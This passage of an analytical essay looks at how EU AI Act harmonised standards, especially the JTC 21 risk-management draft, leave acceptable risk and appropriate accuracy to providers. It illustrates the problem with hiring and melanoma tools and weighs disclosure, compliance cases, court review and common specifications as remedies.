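Article 9(5) requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but does not say who judges. The proposal also required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, considered this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison and made the value judgement more explicit. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and Article 9(5)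 does not require the judgement of acceptability to be reasonable.

JTC 21's draft on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), leaves the provider to decide which risks are acceptable. It requires the provider to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider's management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, evaluates the risks, and controls those that need it. Finally, it compares the remaining risk with its criteria, both for each risk and for the system as a whole. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so it contains no requirements.

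"Objective" criteria may be less strict than they sound. A criterion is objective in one sense if two people who apply it get the same result. A limit of 200 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants meets that definition. A second annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. This should make it harder to choose a number without any support, but evidence alone cannot show how many wrongful rejections are too many.

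Tartaro argues that a strict provider and a lax one can both show formal compliance. Suppose two vendors each test a hiring tool on 1,000 qualified applicants who have taken career breaks. The strict vendor sets a limit of 20 wrongful rejections, and its tool makes 18. The lax vendor sets a limit of 200, and its tool makes 190. Each vendor wrote down its limit before testing and stayed within it. The second tool is more than ten times as likely to wrongly reject such an applicant, but the two vendors' paperwork may be equally good.

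An authority could still challenge the lax vendor, because the Act requires it to reduce risk as far as technically feasible and the draft has it take account of the state of the art. The authority could cite the strict vendor's tool as evidence that a much lower rate is feasible. That argument works if the strict vendor simply has better software, but it is weaker if the strict vendor avoids wrongful rejections by passing more people on to interview, including 300 who are unqualified. The lax vendor can then say that it balanced the two kinds of error differently, and neither the Act nor the draft sets the right balance. Tartaro's point is therefore strongest where preventing one harm causes another.

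### Appropriate accuracy

Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tartaro thinks lawmakers chose the phrase deliberately, because the right level depends on what the system is for and what could go wrong. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Buyers can then see how often a tool fails but, as Veale noted about the proposal, they do not learn whether any declared figure would be too low for the system to be sold legally.

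A tool that diagnoses melanoma will normally need assessment by a notified body because it is also a medical device. Suppose the maker tests it on 1,000 melanomas, 950 in patients with light skin and 50 in patients with dark skin, and it misses 95 of the first group and 20 of the second. The maker can truthfully declare that the tool misses 11.5 per cent of melanomas, although it misses 40 per cent of those in patients with dark skin. Article 13 requires separate figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and "appropriate" is another undefined word, so doctors may not learn of the difference.

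An assessor at the notified body has to decide whether this tool is accurate enough. Existing medical device rules and published clinical studies will help, and the assessor can refuse a certificate, which gives patients more protection than job applicants have. But the maker can choose its notified body and pays it for the assessment. If the standard sets no required level of accuracy, one assessor could reject a miss rate of 40 per cent in a small group while another accepts it, and neither could cite a clause to support the decision.

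| Stage | Hiring tool and "acceptable" risk | Melanoma tool and "appropriate" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Sets no level and names no judge | Sets no level but requires the maker to declare its figures |
| JTC 21 | Has the provider set the criteria | Plans to cover accuracy in a separate part of its trustworthiness framework |
| Before sale | The provider assesses itself | A notified body assesses the tool |
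| After sale | An authority may investigate | An authority may investigate |

### Why the ISO texts were not enough

Europe usually adopts international standards where it can. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and almost three-quarters of CENELEC's come from IEC. ISO and IEC texts also take precedence for harmonised standards, unless they cannot meet the Commission's request. SC 42 had already published a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and guidance on risk, so JTC 21 needed a reason to write its own.

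The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act, as Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Tartaro cites a more basic objection from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service: ISO, IEC and IEEE standards have tended to put the objectives of the organisation using AI before the protection of individuals.

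ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are normally the organisation's own, but the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 1,000 disabled applicants a year. Its vendor expects two of them to sue, at a cost of €20,000 each, while repairing the tool would cost €200,000. The risk to the vendor's finances is €40,000, so by that measure the repair is a waste of money. But if risk is measured by harm to the applicants, it is 1,000 lost chances of a job, whether or not anyone sues.

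This example overstates the contrast, because ISO/IEC 42001 also has companies consider the consequences for individuals and society. But JTC 21, the European committee, settled whose harm counts by excluding "risk faced by organizations" from the scope of its own draft. The vendor therefore could not classify the risk as small just because lawsuits would cost it little. It could still decide that 1,000 unfair rejections are acceptable, because the committee openly deferred the question of how much harm is too much.

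JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, EN 18286, instead of using ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for companies everywhere, while the title of EN 18286 includes the words "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes".

### The drafts and the new deadlines

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that this was the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies can therefore already gain a presumption of conformity for the way they organise their work. The standards closer to the contested questions are further behind:

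| Document | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, applicable as a harmonised standard since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | National bodies have been consulting on the draft since the spring |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging and transparency, among other subjects | At enquiry since 28 May, publication planned for May 2027 |

JTC 21 finished its risk draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment, according to ETUC. The public in Germany could comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a price of at least €173.40 for the draft. A charity for disabled jobseekers would have had those two months to buy the draft, understand it and object to the clause on acceptability. The committee has not finished its separate draft on bias.

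Tartaro attributes the slow progress to having too few experts and too little money for the amount of work. Lawmakers responded by postponing the Act's deadlines. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight have not changed. The Council of the EU (2026) approved the amendment on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline.

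iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for the end of May 2027, which would leave the Commission six months to assess and cite the standard before the first of the new dates. The Commission needed less than three months for EN 18286, so the timetable is possible if nothing else slips, though a standard on quality management was probably easier to assess. More time will help JTC 21 more with test methods than with acceptable risk. Engineers can improve a test in a year, but after another year of meetings industry and civil society may be no closer to agreeing on how many wrongful rejections to tolerate.

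### What courts review

A person who thinks a harmonised standard tolerates too much harm can try to go to court. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over stone that an Irish builder had bought, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can therefore interpret them. The Court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people previously had to buy. These rulings make standards easier to access and give judges authority over their meaning, but neither establishes that a court will review whether a committee made a good value choice.

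The cigarette case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), shows how narrow the review can be. A 2014 EU directive required laboratories to measure emissions with four ISO methods, so these standards had more legal force than harmonised standards, which companies may choose to follow. The Dutch foundation and its allies wanted the authorities to take filter cigarettes off the market because of evidence they had about the filters' ventilation holes. A Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive's measurement rule was valid.

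In February 2022 the Court upheld the rule, accepting that lawmakers may refer to ISO standards without printing them in the Official Journal. An unpublished standard can bind companies that have access to it through the national standards bodies, but not the general public. The Court held that the tobacco industry's part in writing the methods did not by itself make the rule invalid. It did not weigh the evidence that the machine underestimated what smokers inhale, because judges assess a law by the facts at the time of its adoption, and the studies submitted were newer than the directive.

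Most evidence that a hiring tool discriminates appears only after companies have begun to use it, so someone who objected to a standard on hiring tools could meet the same obstacle.

The Parliament and the member states can also lodge a formal objection if they think a cited standard does not fully satisfy the Act. The Commission must then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the EU courts can hear actions for annulment that follow such objections. Germany brought such actions over standards for construction products and lost its appeals in 2020. An objector also has to show that the standard falls short of the law. That is difficult when the law requires only "acceptable" risk, because a standard that tells providers to define acceptability arguably meets that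 requirement.

A court could eventually interpret the word "acceptable" in the Act and rule that a vendor's limit was too lax. That would be the most authoritative answer, but it would probably come years after the tool went on sale, and only if somebody with a suitable case could afford to bring it.

### Disclosure by default

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), consider what the European committees could do about such questions. The committees could answer them, which would give unelected experts a power they should not have, or record whatever consensus already exists. The three researchers find that one major standards body has usually recorded existing consensus, but they warn that this creates a false sense of safety and passes the hard decisions to developers and users.

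They recommend a third pathway, which they call ethical disclosure by default. Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people close to the system's use would make the value choices with that information. For the hiring tools, JTC 21 might require every vendor to publish the rate of wrongful rejections for applicants with career breaks, disabled applicants and other groups, measured the same way. An employer and its works council could then compare the strict vendor's 18 with the lax vendor's 190.

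Requiring vendors to publish their error rates would be an improvement, because it would give them a reason to lower those rates. It would also need less agreement, since people who disagree about the right error rate may still agree that buyers should know a product's actual rate. The committee would have to choose what vendors measure, but it could require several measures, whereas a pass mark would need only one.

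This approach is weak because it relies on local decision-makers. An employer with a works council may be able to decide well, but an applicant cannot choose which tool the employer uses, and a small town buying benefits software may have no one who can interpret the figures. A buyer's interests may also conflict with those of the people affected. The lax vendor's tool costs less to use because it sends fewer people to interview, so an employer who sees both sets of figures might prefer it. Disclosure therefore works best if somebody can also refuse a system because of what its vendor discloses.

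### A compliance case

Tartaro proposes a compliance case, in which a provider writes a structured argument that its system meets the law, supports each claim with evidence, and defends the value judgements as well as the measurements. It is related to the safety case, which operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used to argue that an installation is safe enough. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar assurance case, which the provider updates whenever it retrains the model, changes the data or uses the system in new conditions.

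The lax vendor's case would have to contain something like this:

- Claim: a limit of 200 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants is acceptable.
- Evidence: the test results, and the costs of a lower limit.
- Reason: employers cannot afford to interview the additional applicants.
- Objection: a competitor makes 18 wrongful rejections.
- Reply: the competitor's customers interview 300 unqualified people.

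An assessor who finds the compliance case unconvincing can say which step fails. If the vendor recorded only that it had a criterion and met it, the assessor would have nothing to dispute. The compliance case therefore handles the problem of the strict and the lax provider well, because the difference between them appears in the material the assessor examines.

This approach depends on having a critical reader, however. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so a vendor might write and approve its own case, and no one else would read it until an authority asked for it. Where a notified body does the assessment, its assessor would read the case, but would need some idea of what counts as a good reason, and assessors may disagree about that. Publishing the cases, along with the authorities' decisions on them, could gradually produce a shared view, much as court judgments do. Vendors would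 object, correctly in some cases, that the evidence contains trade secrets.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that does not comply. It can also do this if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

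The Commission's power suits value questions better than JTC 21's procedure does. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, has to consult representatives of the member states, and publishes what it adopts without charge. If it decided that a hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 50 in 1,000 qualified applicants from any group, people would at least know who was responsible, and it would no longer matter how many of the experts on JTC 21 worked for industry.

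If the Commission used its Article 41 power, it would still have to set a numerical limit on unfairness, and it has no better method than the committee for choosing one. Its officials also know less about building such tools than the engineers do. The Commission may also prefer to avoid the blame, since it avoids an argument with both industry and civil society when the committee leaves the limit to companies. Article 41 is a fallback, so the Commission won't use it as long as JTC 21 delivers a standard it can cite.

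In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's standardisation rules that would clarify when it may use common specifications and allow interim documents to support conformity. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the aim is to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Speed is a good reason to fall back on common specifications when companies need a test method by a certain date. It would be unfortunate if the Commission used them only against delay, because the fundamental rights ground is the one that fits when a standard arrives on time but leaves the hardest question open.

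The Commission might also do more to open up the committees. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's supervision of JTC 21, but two days later called on it to make the process more transparent, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). More openness would let outsiders see who argued for leaving the limit to providers, but providers would still set it.

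### Leaving fundamental rights out of standards

A more radical remedy is to keep fundamental rights out of harmonised standards altogether. The best argument for it is Gornet and Maxwell's point that whether a right has been violated depends on context, so a judge has to decide. They still think standards can help spread good practice. They add that the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment among the subjects of technical specifications, but not fundamental rights.

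Ho-Dac, a volunteer member of the French committee on AI, takes the opposite view. The Act classes many systems as high-risk because they can infringe people's rights, so a standard on reducing those risks has to deal with rights. She does not regard this as a retreat by lawmakers, because the standards support the Act and engineers can learn from them what fundamental rights require. She also accepts many of the criticisms of the standardisation process and wants rights experts to take part in it.

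Ho-Dac is right about hiring tools, because almost everything that can go wrong with them concerns equality, privacy or access to work. If JTC 21 removed rights from its risk standard, the standard would cover hardly any of a hiring tool's risks. The vendor would still have to judge whether those risks were acceptable under Article 9(5), with even less guidance than before.

But Gornet and Maxwell are right about the presumption. A good procedure for finding risks to equality is useful even if it cannot prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. Annex ZA determines which parts of the Act a standard covers, so JTC 21 could keep fundamental rights in its risk standard and state in Annex ZA that following the procedure gives a presumption only for the procedural parts of Article 9. The vendor would then have to show by other means, such as a compliance case, that the remaining risk was acceptable.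 If JTC 21 did not do this, the Commission could cite the standard with a restriction that has the same effect.

Companies would dislike this solution because it would remove some of the certainty that makes harmonised standards attractive. But that certainty is hard to justify if it rests on a limit the company chose for itself.

### The case for relying on standards

Bisconti and Galisai defend standards as necessary despite their difficulties. A duty to manage risk that exists only in a law is a general principle, and engineers cannot carry it out until somebody turns it into tasks, documents and tests. Without standards, every provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have to judge each one from scratch. Comparing the strict vendor with the lax one would be difficult if one reported wrongful rejections and the other reported customer satisfaction.

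They acknowledge that a model can give different answers to the same question, so a laboratory that repeats a test may not get the same result. They suggest that standards define how much a measured property may vary under controlled changes, and that laboratories report the variation. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

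They also agree with the critics that a general AI standard cannot set meaningful limits for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose adding sector profiles. The general standard would define the tests, and a profile for clinical tools, for example, would set the minimum share of diseases a tool must detect and require reliable results across specified groups of patients.

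This is convincing for medicine, where health authorities already compare the benefits and harms of treatments and a profile could use their methods. It is less convincing for hiring or social benefits, where a narrower scope would not settle the dispute about limits. The sector standards that Gornet proposes have the same problem. Bisconti and Galisai put the thresholds in the profiles but do not explain who would have the authority to choose them.

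Their argument therefore justifies relying on standards more for the evidence than for the decision. Every alternative needs common tests. Disclosure means little if every vendor measures something different, a compliance case needs evidence that an assessor can check, and a common specification with a limit of 50 wrongful rejections has to define a wrongful rejection. Standards bodies are well placed to supply these tests and definitions, and could do so before anyone agrees on the limit.
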